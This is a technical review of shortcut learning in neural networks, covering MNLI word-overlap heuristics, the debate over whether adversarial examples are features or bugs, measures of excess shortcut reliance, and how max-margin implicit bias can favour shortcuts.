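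The core feature of a comment is also hard to define without including identity. Whether a remark is an insult can depend on whom it is about, so a core-only predictor that ignored every mention of identity would lose legitimate meaning. The identity annotation would then look informative because it restored some of that meaning. A better check would be to have new annotators judge pairs of comments that differ only in the group they mention. Systematic differences within the pairs would be evidence that identity affects the labels themselves.

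### Word overlap in MNLI

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. MNLI is a widely used collection of such pairs, with 392,702 training examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied whether networks trained on MNLI follow the rule that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule correctly predicts that "The tall nurse thanked the pilot" implies "The nurse thanked the pilot", but it also wrongly predicts that the same premise implies "The pilot thanked the nurse".

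McCoy and colleagues counted how often the training data support this rule and two narrower versions of it:

| Heuristic: the premise implies | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made from its words | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Any complete grammatical unit within it | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

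The counts in each row include those in the rows below. Of the 261 examples that contradict the broadest rule, word overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A network could keep the word-overlap rule and handle these examples with a second heuristic, that a negation missing from the hypothesis signals contradiction. Only 128 examples would then count against word overlap.

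These figures show that overlap is highly predictive by itself. In principle, it shouldn't add anything for a reader who understands both sentences, since their meaning determines whether one implies the other. Overlap could still be informative if the crowdworkers who labelled MNLI had used the same heuristic. McCoy and colleagues' test of human readers is some evidence against this. On sentences built to separate the heuristics from the right answer, crowdworkers were right 75% of the time when the premise implied the hypothesis and 77% when it didn't. If they had been using the heuristic, they would have been right more often when the premise implied the hypothesis. Three linguists averaged 97%, so the sentences contain enough information to settle the answer in nearly all cases.

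Word overlap is therefore probably a suboptimal heuristic, but using it raises the average training loss very little. A rule that gave every pair with full overlap an 89% probability of implication would have a loss of about 0.49 bits on those pairs. Since they make up 0.6% of the training set, a perfect rule would lower the average loss by only 0.003 bits. This helps explain how a network can do well on MNLI while getting almost all pairs with full overlap but no implication wrong. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested scored below 10% on most types of sentence where the heuristics fail. BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

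The researchers then added 30,000 examples of the kinds in their test to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT now did very well on the test, and its accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Giving up the heuristic therefore did not measurably reduce its accuracy on the original distribution, as we would expect if overlap adds no information. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison uses accuracy rather than log-loss and BERT also learned new things from the extra examples.

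The verdict on a shortcut depends on what the model can express. One of the other models ignores word order, so it cannot tell "The nurse thanked the pilot" from "The pilot thanked the nurse". With the additional data, its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Overlap may be part of the best rule such a model can express. If a conditional information test used this model to represent meaning, overlap would look more informative than it is. A third model, which processes sentences as grammatical trees, also lost accuracy on MNLI, from 67.0% to 63.9%, so ignoring word order can't be the only reason for such losses.

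### Features that nobody can name

The test requires annotating the shortcut, which people can't do for a feature they can't perceive. Such features are central to a dispute about *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. One explanation is that the alterations exploit "bugs", quirks of a particular trained network that have nothing to do with the data. Another is that they change real patterns that predict the label but that people can't perceive.

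In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued for the second explanation. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, and call it useful if that number correlates with the label. A useful feature is *robust* if it stays useful even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to the input, and *non-robust* if it doesn't.

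Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and altered it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". They altered and relabelled the rest of the training set in the same way, so that every label looks wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. If the alterations were only quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

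| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row shows the strictest version of the test. If every dog is relabeled "cat", a network that learned from the visible animal would classify real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing. A score of 43.7% means that the network learned largely from the alterations, even though the visible content also predicted the new labels. The version with random classes is less strict because, as a commentator on the paper pointed out, small alterations can add a little of the target class's visible features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and obtained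 62.0% and 33.4%.

### Predictive is not the same as informative

The relabelling experiment shows that non-robust features, which people cannot see, predict the label by themselves, so I(Y; S) is positive when S is those features. It doesn't show whether I(Y; S | C) is positive, where C is the visible features. If the visible features determine the class of every photograph, the non-robust ones are redundant, like colour in case (b), and the optimal predictor doesn't need them.

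Ilyas and colleagues write that a classifier will use any useful feature to lower its loss. This follows from the simplified loss in their framework, which rewards correlation with the label without limit. It does not hold for the population minimum of cross-entropy when another feature already determines the label. They also describe an artificial distribution that many classifiers fit perfectly. One of these classifiers is fully robust, but standard training finds a fragile one. By the definitions here, the two are tied because both fit the distribution perfectly.

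Adversarially trained networks, which are trained to withstand alterations, have to rely mainly on robust features. Comparing them with standard networks does not settle whether non-robust features add information about the label. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, a standard network classified 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and an adversarially trained one 87.8%. The gap could mean that non-robust features add information that raises accuracy by about six points. But it could also be the false positive described above, because present robust networks may not extract well the visible features that people use to recognise objects.

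### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the other kind also exists. He searched for alterations that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still assigned high confidence to the original class. The alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as a standard attack. Only 0.8% of them fooled a freshly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

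Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, this time changing each class to a fixed other class. Networks trained on standard adversarial examples scored 23.7% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and those trained on his special ones scored 2.5%. The latter networks scored below the 10% expected from guessing because they had learned the visible content with its wrong label. They scored 75.9% when he counted the shifted labels as correct. His alterations therefore contained almost nothing that helps to classify other pictures.

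He also built a dataset in which fragility cannot come from the data. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier separates the black images from the white ones and withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A network trained on 10,000 such images was robust after one pass through the data. By the time it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. Memorising the wrong labels made it fragile, so this is a clear case of a learned rule that is worse than an available alternative.

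In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and the rest of the original team accepted these results. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing the bugs would not remove the problem. Another commentator had suggested that the second network in their experiment was just copying the first. The team replied that the effect appears across different architectures, which rules out copying the weights, and that copied features would not help on ordinary pictures unless they generalized.

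Nakkiran objects that every distribution has useful non-robust features under the formal definition. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on altered inputs. The constructed feature adds no information about the label beyond what the robust one provides, so its existence can't show that the optimal predictor needs non-robust features.

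### Separating the two kinds

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful beyond ordinary classification. They made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on each by four methods. One was standard training with labels, and the other three used no labels and instead had the network do tasks such as filling in missing parts of a picture or removing noise from it. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could label pictures using what each network had learned, as a fraction of its accuracy when the network was trained on the original pictures. For the least successful method, the score was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134.

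Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This is reasonable as a claim about what different methods can extract, but mutual information is a property of the data and doesn't depend on how a network learns. A feature could therefore be informative about the label and still be of little use for filling in missing parts of a picture. The comparison also favored training with labels, because the non-robust features came from networks trained that way.

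Crawford and colleagues developed a way to sort individual adversarial examples. For each attacked network, they train four more of the same design from different random starting points. They measure how much the alteration to a picture changes the average output of these four, and divide that by the typical difference in output between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the alteration also shifts the other networks' output from one class to the other, which suggests that the attack altered features of the data. A value near 0 points to a bug in the attacked network alone.

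Weak attacks exploit many bugs, while strong ones mostly change features that other networks also use. When the attacker could change each colour value by only 1 step out of 255, 64.3% of the successful examples scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. The bugs are also less stable than the features. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct class 86% of the time, whereas standard adversarial examples kept the attacker's class 95% of the time.

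Better standard training can remove many of the bugs while leaving the non-robust features in place. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if they shift slightly. At 1 step, it reduced the share of examples scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

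That pattern is consistent with the shared features being distribution-optimal, but agreement between networks is weak evidence for this because networks of the same design also share inductive biases. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, every network relied on the same 95% reliable coordinate rather than on others that were always right. An attack on that coordinate would have transferred perfectly between the networks, and the coordinate would have counted as a feature of the data under Crawford and colleagues' measure. That classification would be correct, but relying on the coordinate was still a suboptimal heuristic.

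*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes another explanation, that attackers exploit interference between features. This interference arises from *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In an image network, adversarial training reduced superposition.

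*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes the network drop non-robust features, so it can store the remaining features with less overlap. On artificial data where the experimenters knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. The link between robustness and superposition in image networks is therefore compatible with either account of where the fragility comes from.

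## Comparing the trained network with the optimum

To measure how much of a network's reliance on a shortcut is a fault, we must subtract the reliance that the optimal predictor would show. If we shuffle the colours among the Coloured MNIST test images, a trained classifier's accuracy might fall from 85% to 50%. The Bayes-optimal predictor would lose the same 35 points, because it always predicts the label that colour indicates, so this drop is not evidence of a fault. If we shuffle the backgrounds of the composite birds, and the two kinds of bird are equally common, a rule that used only the background would fall from 95% to 50%. The optimal predictor would lose nothing there, so the whole drop is a fault.

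### Measuring the excess

Hermann and colleagues based a measure on this subtraction, using artificial data for which they could compute the optimum. Each example starts as two numbers, a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c. Both follow a normal distribution whose mean is positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which the sign of its value matches the label. The researchers set the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and kept the shortcut's between 0.5 and 0.9. Within each class, the two values had a correlation of 0.6.

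They built each input by multiplying each of the two values by an amplification factor, placing it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and adding the results. Amplification is one form of availability. It makes a feature account for more of the variation in the input without changing the feature's relation to the label. They amplified the shortcut up to 64 times as much as the core feature.

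After training a network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on a grid of 900 probes that covered the plane of possible values evenly. The two features are uncorrelated on this grid, so the test can separate their effects. With n probes and the network's decisions ŷ coded as 1 or 0,

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_s,ᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_c,ᵢ)| )

A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is then

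bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance ranges from −1 to +1. Hermann and colleagues also give this range for the bias, but the bias could in principle reach 2, if a network used only the shortcut and the optimal classifier used only the core feature.

For these data the optimal boundary is a straight line, which a standard method called linear discriminant analysis can find. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier gives it about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature, so its reliance is −0.67. A linear classifier with a reliance of −0.14 would have a bias of 0.53, the same as a trained network that Hermann and colleagues show as an example. Someone who looked only at its reliance might still approve of it, because it would use the core feature slightly more than the shortcut.

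An excess of this size barely affects ordinary accuracy. The core feature alone gives 90.0%, the linear classifier with a bias of 0.53 gives 90.2%, and the optimal classifier gives 90.7%. On 1,000 held-out examples, the linear classifier makes about five more mistakes than the optimal one. Near-optimal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on each feature by the right amount.

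Predictivity alone does not determine the optimal reliance on a shortcut. Because the two features share some of their noise, the optimal classifier would ignore a shortcut that was right about 78% of the time. Below that level, it would use the shortcut in reverse to correct for noise in the core feature. The reliance formula takes absolute values, so it would count this reversed use as ordinary reliance. The measure is easiest to interpret when the features are equally predictive, because the optimal reliance is then zero.

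### What increases the excess

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In their main experiments, Hermann and colleagues used a network with eight layers of 128 units and averaged the results over ten runs. The pattern also appeared when they changed the correlation within classes to 0.4 or 0.8.

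They then varied the network while keeping the data fixed, with a shortcut that had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times. Deeper networks had a larger bias. In another comparison, the features were equally predictive and the amplification was 32. Networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than a network with linear units. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, while linear models stayed relatively close to the optimum.

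Availability can also depend on how deeply a feature is embedded in the input. Hermann and colleagues passed the core feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input, and used fewer layers for the shortcut. Trained networks relied more on the shortcut, even though both features had the same amplification.

The image test used pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the shortcut and core values respectively. The shapes were placed at random without overlap. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, was trained to classify the pictures. When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle's area increased to five times that of the square. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even where its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually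 cover more of a photograph than the object does, so size alone may explain part of their influence.

All these networks minimised squared error rather than cross-entropy. The best possible function under squared error makes the same decisions as the Bayes-optimal predictor, so the comparison is still valid. However, the size of the bias might differ under standard training.

Hermann and colleagues also resampled Waterbirds so that the bird's predictivity stayed at 0.99 while the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 did much better on pictures where bird and background agreed and much worse where they conflicted, while the optimal classifier changed far less. The network started from random weights and had only 1,200 training pictures, so some of its extra reliance on the background may come from a shortage of data. But networks relied more on the bird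 when it was enlarged, when patches of the background were removed, or when the background lost its colour, which suggests that availability is another cause.

A similar test on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the shortcut, is harder to interpret because annotators may well have judged smiling people more attractive. In that case, smiling is part of what the label means.

### What the kernel analysis shows

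Hermann and colleagues used the *neural tangent kernel* to explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks. This function measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks, it stays nearly constant during training, so one can treat training as a regression with that kernel. The network's output is a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are basic functions of the input.

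The analysis concerns how rescaling a single feature changes the learned function. Under its assumptions, the kernel of a two-layer linear network has only one eigenfunction that matters. Rescaling a feature can change the size of the output but not its shape, so the network is not biased toward the more available feature.

With rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, two eigenfunctions matter and their mixture can change. The network is then more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class means from zero. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, their μ values are 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeds the core feature's by 24%. When two features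 are equally predictive, their μ values are equal, so the network is always more sensitive to the more available one.

This result shows which feature the network prefers, but not how large the preference is in practice. The analysis measures sensitivity using derivatives, of which the first eight are the same for both features and the ninth differs. The proof also replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples lie close to their class means. Finally, the result compares the two features without subtracting the preference an optimal classifier would have, so it shows excess preference most clearly when the features are equally predictive.

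Lim and colleagues call the assumption of tightly packed examples somewhat risky, since real data are more scattered. In their analysis, scattered examples give the linear kernel additional eigenfunctions, and linear networks are biased towards features of the larger clusters. This does not contradict the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, because the best boundary of any kind in their data is a straight line, so a linear network can match the optimum. No linear function can match the optimum on the four-cluster data described earlier.

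Lim and colleagues also propose a measure of availability for real images. They label every example as a feature alone would suggest, and calculate how well these labels align with the directions that the network learns fastest, according to its kernel. On Waterbirds and CelebA, with a pretrained ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut were more available than the true ones. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result partly follows from the choice. They warn that the measure may miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. Availability can help explain why a network relies on a feature, but it does not show how much reliance is optimal.

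### Comparing held-out loss when the optimum is unknown

For real data there is usually no formula for the optimal classifier. We have to replace it with the best reference model we can train, and compare the trained network with that reference on fresh examples from the training distribution. The reference might be a larger network, one with better pretraining, or one trained on images with the shortcut masked.

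If the reference has a clearly lower loss, the original network is suboptimal, because the optimum must be at least as good as the reference. Otherwise, the comparison is inconclusive, since both models may share the same fault. Even a lower loss does not show that the shortcut caused the original network's higher loss, because a larger reference network might recognise birds better in every setting while relying on the background just as much.

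An estimate of the lowest achievable error can show how much a trained network could still improve. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies estimates from *soft labels*, which give the probability of a class for each example instead of a single answer. In a task with two classes, an optimal classifier picks the more likely class, so its chance of error on an example is the probability of the other class. If the probabilities of the positive class for three pictures are 100%, 90% and 60%, the lowest achievable error on them is the average of 0, 10% and 40%, or about 17%.

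One can approximate soft labels by asking many people to classify each picture, but they need to see the same version of the picture that the network receives. For one version of the CIFAR-10 test set, roughly 50 people labelled a shrunken copy of each picture, while the original labels came from the full-sized pictures. The error floor estimated from the new labels was higher than the actual error of a Vision Transformer, a widely used image model, which is impossible for a true floor.

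Sampling error also matters when the lowest achievable error is small. Ushio and colleagues prove that, in a two-class version of this dataset, averaging about 50 answers underestimates this error by at most 0.28 percentage points. This bound is much tighter than earlier ones, but it is still larger than the Vision Transformer's error of 0.05%.

Calibration does not necessarily fix bad soft labels. If half the examples are positive and a predictor always reports 50%, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the lowest possible error calculated from them is 50%, even for an easy task. Ushio and colleagues show that isotonic calibration, which adjusts the probabilities without changing their order, can recover the correct lowest error when the original order is correct.

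*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends the approach to measures that suit data where one label is much rarer than the other, such as the average of the error rates in the two classes. These measures do not balance the groups within a class, so blond men could still have almost no influence on the result for CelebA.

### Comparing losses by group

Comparing losses on majority and minority examples can show whether the shortcut causes a gap in the average loss. The examples must be held out, because networks can memorise the minority examples during training. Delzer and Bender found this effect stronger when two groups were rare instead of one.

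Better performance on the minority does not by itself show that the original network was suboptimal. The table below gives the expected losses, calculated with natural logarithms, for four idealised rules. The bird rule is invented and has a loss of 0.10 whatever the background.

| Rule | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average at training proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST: colour and shape, combined optimally | 0.15 | 1.52 | 0.35 |
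| Coloured MNIST: shape only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Composite birds: background only | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Composite birds: imperfect bird rule | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In both tasks, dropping the shortcut helps the minority a great deal and hurts the majority. When we weight each group by its share of the training distribution, dropping the background rule improves overall performance on the birds, so that rule was suboptimal. The colour rule was optimal for Coloured MNIST, where dropping it worsens overall performance.

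Some published measures use only the minority column. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compare a standard network with one trained to give rare groups more weight. Their statistic is

K = log [ P(labels of worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of worst group | standard model) ]

K is positive when the reweighted model predicts the worst group better. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and 0.80 for a version of Coloured MNIST. For MNLI it was −0.15, so reweighting did not help there.

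K is a reasonable measure of how much a correlation harms the worst group, which is what Bell and colleagues designed it for, but it cannot separate suboptimal heuristics from shortcuts that are optimal on the training distribution. When they added noise to the birds in Waterbirds, K went up. Noise makes the bird harder to identify and the background more useful as evidence, so K can be higher when using the shortcut is better justified.

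The reweighted model can still serve as a reference if one first recalibrates it on examples in the original proportions. Otherwise its probabilities reflect a distribution in which the groups are equally common, and its average loss will be higher than it would be after recalibration.

### Shuffling one feature at a time

A permutation test directly measures how much a model relies on a feature. It shuffles that feature's values among the held-out examples, leaves everything else in place, and measures how much the model's loss rises or its accuracy falls. Subtracting the reference model's result from the trained network's estimates the trained network's excess reliance on the feature. On images, the test moves colours or backgrounds from one picture to another, and visible traces of the editing can affect the result.

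In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue that such tests can mislead when features are correlated. They simulated the data, so they knew how much each of the ten features mattered. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to depend more on these two than on three others that were equally important. For linear models, it ranked the features correctly. Shuffling created combinations that hardly ever occurred in training, such as a large value of one correlated feature with a small value of the other, and the random forests and neural networks predicted poorly on them.

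The objection is weaker when the goal is to predict what a network will do once a correlation breaks. A waterbird on land is unusual in training, but it is the kind of picture that causes errors later. The objection is stronger when shuffling produces impossible inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of children with retirement status.

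Borgonovo and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which keep each new value plausible given the other features. A simple version here is to shuffle the shortcut only among examples with the same value of the core feature. For composite bird images, this means swapping backgrounds among waterbirds and, separately, among landbirds.

However, the restricted shuffle cannot measure reliance. After the exchange, 95% of waterbirds are still on water, so even a rule that looks only at the background has the same average accuracy as before. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes the general point that restricted shuffling can greatly understate the importance of correlated features. Restricted shuffling estimates the loss of accuracy from dropping a feature and retraining without it.

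This makes the restricted shuffle useful as a second test. The figures below assume equally common labels.

| Rule | Accuracy lost when shuffling the shortcut freely | Accuracy lost when shuffling it within each core value |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal predictor on Coloured MNIST | 35 points | 26 points |
| Background-only rule on composite birds | 45 points | 0 |

If performance drops under free shuffling, the model uses the shortcut. If it also drops under restricted shuffling, the shortcut carries information that the core feature lacks, which the conditional information test would also show. If it drops only under free shuffling, the shortcut is probably redundant. As with the information test, log-loss is more sensitive than accuracy, and a poor measure of the core feature can make a redundant shortcut look informative.

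Comparing the network with only one reference model may also be too narrow. Borgonovo and colleagues describe an approach that measures how much models rely on a feature, across all models whose loss is close to the best. If every such model uses the shortcut, good performance on the training distribution probably requires it. If some use it heavily and others ignore it, the shortcut and the other features work about equally well on that distribution.

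### Repeating the training at several dataset sizes

Testing a single trained network measures how much it relies on the shortcut, but not whether that reliance would grow or shrink with more data. The description-length formula that Marty and colleagues use, L(p) + N × D(p), predicts when reliance should grow and when it should shrink. As before, L(p) is the length of the rule's description and D(p) is its excess loss per example, both measured here in bits.

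In their variant of Coloured MNIST, the images come from two environments. In one, green goes with digits below 5 and red with the rest, and in the other the colours are reversed.

In scenario A, three quarters of the images come from the same environment, so colour alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Digit shape always predicts it correctly but is harder to learn. Colour is therefore a suboptimal heuristic, and a learner that uses it needs 0.81 more bits per example than one that uses shape. This difference accumulates as the sample grows, so more data removes the shortcut.

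In scenario B, the environments are equally common, so colour alone doesn't predict the label. Random label errors limit the accuracy of predictions from shape to 85%. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carries one of 50 patterns reserved for its environment. These watermarks don't predict the label alone either, but they identify the environment, which determines how colour relates to the label. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the erroneous ones. This shortcut is distribution-optimal but complicated. Using shape instead takes about 0.61 more bits per example, so with enough data the shortcut's savings outweigh its complexity.

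Setting the total lengths of two rules equal gives the sample size at which the preference should change. The two thresholds are

N_min = (L_core − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_core)

N_max = (L_optimal − L_core) / (D_core − D_optimal)

The learner relies on the simple shortcut below N_min and on the complex, optimal shortcut above N_max. If N_min is less than N_max, it should rely on the core feature between them. Each additional 1,000 bits of complexity delays the change by about 1,230 examples in scenario A and 1,640 in scenario B.

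Marty and colleagues estimated L for each feature by randomising all the others and training networks from scratch on larger and larger samples. They then added up how much worse these networks did on new examples than the final one. They used permutation tests to find the sample size at which an ordinary network switched from relying more on one feature to relying more on the other, as shown by which feature reduced accuracy more when shuffled.

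As mentioned earlier, predicted and observed sizes were closely correlated. The direction of the changes also matched the theory. In scenario A, networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable. In scenario B, they switched to watermarks sooner when shape was less reliable, and later when there were more watermark patterns. The networks changed more gradually than the theory predicts, and near a threshold they used both features to some extent.

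To apply the idea to an existing dataset, one can train on random subsets of increasing size, with the group proportions held constant, and measure reliance and held-out loss each time. The results suggest different diagnoses:

| Reliance as the sample grows | Held-out loss | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | A suboptimal heuristic that more data is removing |
| Rises | Falls | A distribution-optimal shortcut that takes many examples to learn |
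| Stays level | Close to the best reference | A distribution-optimal shortcut already in use, or a tie |
| Stays level | Above the best reference | A suboptimal heuristic that more data alone may not remove |

The range of sizes matters because the trend can reverse. In scenario B, reliance on digit shape first rose and then fell, so someone who stopped at a middle size would have expected more data to help. Small subsets also contain very few exceptions. A tenth of the Waterbirds training set would have five or six waterbirds on land, and the result could depend heavily on which ones were included. Marty and colleagues repeated each run ten times for samples of up to 500 images and three times for larger ones.

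They note that their theory compares rules that use separate sets of features, some of them perfectly predictive, whereas real tasks usually have many partly predictive features that interact. On such tasks, a learner might blend features at every sample size and never switch between rules. They also tested only a small network on simple images, because estimating description lengths requires training many networks from scratch.

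The thresholds also depend on what the network has learned before. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex rules, because the network already contains some of the necessary structure. This would lower N_min, so a pretrained network could move to the core feature with fewer examples. Pretraining could also lower N_max if it made the complex shortcut easier to extract. Runs of the dataset-size test on a pretrained model should therefore all start from the same pretrained weights.

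## How a preference for large margins favours a shortcut

In some of these experiments, a larger sample moved a network from the shortcut to the core feature. This doesn't explain why a network would rely on a shortcut when the core feature alone can bring its training loss to zero. Puli and colleagues argue that this happens because gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps enlarging margins after the network has classified every training example correctly.

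### Why gradient descent approaches the smallest norm

A linear classifier for two classes, with labels y = +1 and −1, gives an input x the score w·x, where w is the vector of weights. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), and its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). If the training data are *separable*, meaning that some weights give every example a positive margin, then doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. No finite weights therefore minimise the loss, and the weights grow without limit during training. The classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of w, but many directions separate the data.

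Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which of these directions gradient descent approaches. Once margins are large, each example pulls the weights towards yx with a strength of about e^(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins pull hardest. An example with a margin of 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a margin of 20.

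As the weights keep growing, nearly all of each update comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and the total of these updates eventually dwarfs the starting weights. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of those examples with positive coefficients. This is also the condition that identifies the solution ŵ of a different problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example

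Here ‖w‖², the squared norm, is the sum of the squared weights. Minimising it while keeping every margin at least 1 gives the same direction as maximising the smallest margin for a fixed norm, so ŵ is called the *max-margin classifier*. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the weights are ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows much more slowly. The result holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small constant step size.

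The direction of the weights converges slowly, with its distance from the limit shrinking roughly as 1/log t, while the training loss shrinks as 1/t. As the weights grow, the model also becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes on new examples. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000, but the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. This is another reason to recalibrate models before comparing their held-out losses.

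### A linear example with a perfect core feature

Puli and colleagues built data in which each input has the form

x = (10z, y, δ)

The second coordinate is the core feature and equals the label. The shortcut z equals the label 90% of the time, and the factor of 10 makes it more available. The remaining 298 coordinates, δ, are random noise unrelated to the label. A weight of 1 on the core coordinate and 0 on the others gives every example a margin of exactly 1.

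Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The training loss fell to around one billionth and training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the data.

| Group | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (shortcut matches the label) | 100% | about 90% |
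| Minority (shortcut contradicts the label) | 100% | about 30% |

At the original proportions, these figures give an accuracy of about 84% on new examples. The shortcut alone would give 90%, and the core feature 100%. The learned rule is therefore a suboptimal heuristic. It matches the core feature's accuracy on the training sample because the model used the noise coordinates to memorise the minority examples.

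### Why the shortcut can cost less

A weight of 1 on the core coordinate adds one unit to an example's margin and 1 to the squared norm. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds the same margin for a majority example but only 0.01 to the squared norm. However, the shortcut lowers the margins of minority examples, so something else must raise them again.

Weights on the noise coordinates can raise the minority examples' margins. Suppose these weights are a small multiple γ of the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. With k minority examples and d dimensions, each minority example's margin rises by about γd, because its own noise is part of the sum. A majority example's noise is not part of the sum and overlaps with it only by chance, so its margin changes by about γ√(kd). With enough dimensions, the first effect is much larger than the second.

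If γ is 2/d, each minority example gains about two units of margin. One cancels the damage from the shortcut, and the other leaves the example with a margin of 1. If B is the factor that scales the shortcut, this classifier has a squared norm of about

4k/d + 1/B²

To complete the proof, Puli and colleagues had to compare the shortcut classifier's norm with that of every classifier that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut. These classifiers may also use the noise, so their norms can be well below 1, but their squared norms are still at least about 1/(4 + d/(10k)). With 10 minority examples, 100,000 dimensions and a scale factor of 100, the shortcut classifier has a squared norm of about 0.0005, while the others have at least about 0.0010. The max-margin classifier must therefore rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

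### What the theorem requires

Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier for n training examples of this form. It requires n to exceed some constant, and three further conditions:

k < n/10

d ≥ C₁ k log(3n)

B > C₂ √(d/k)

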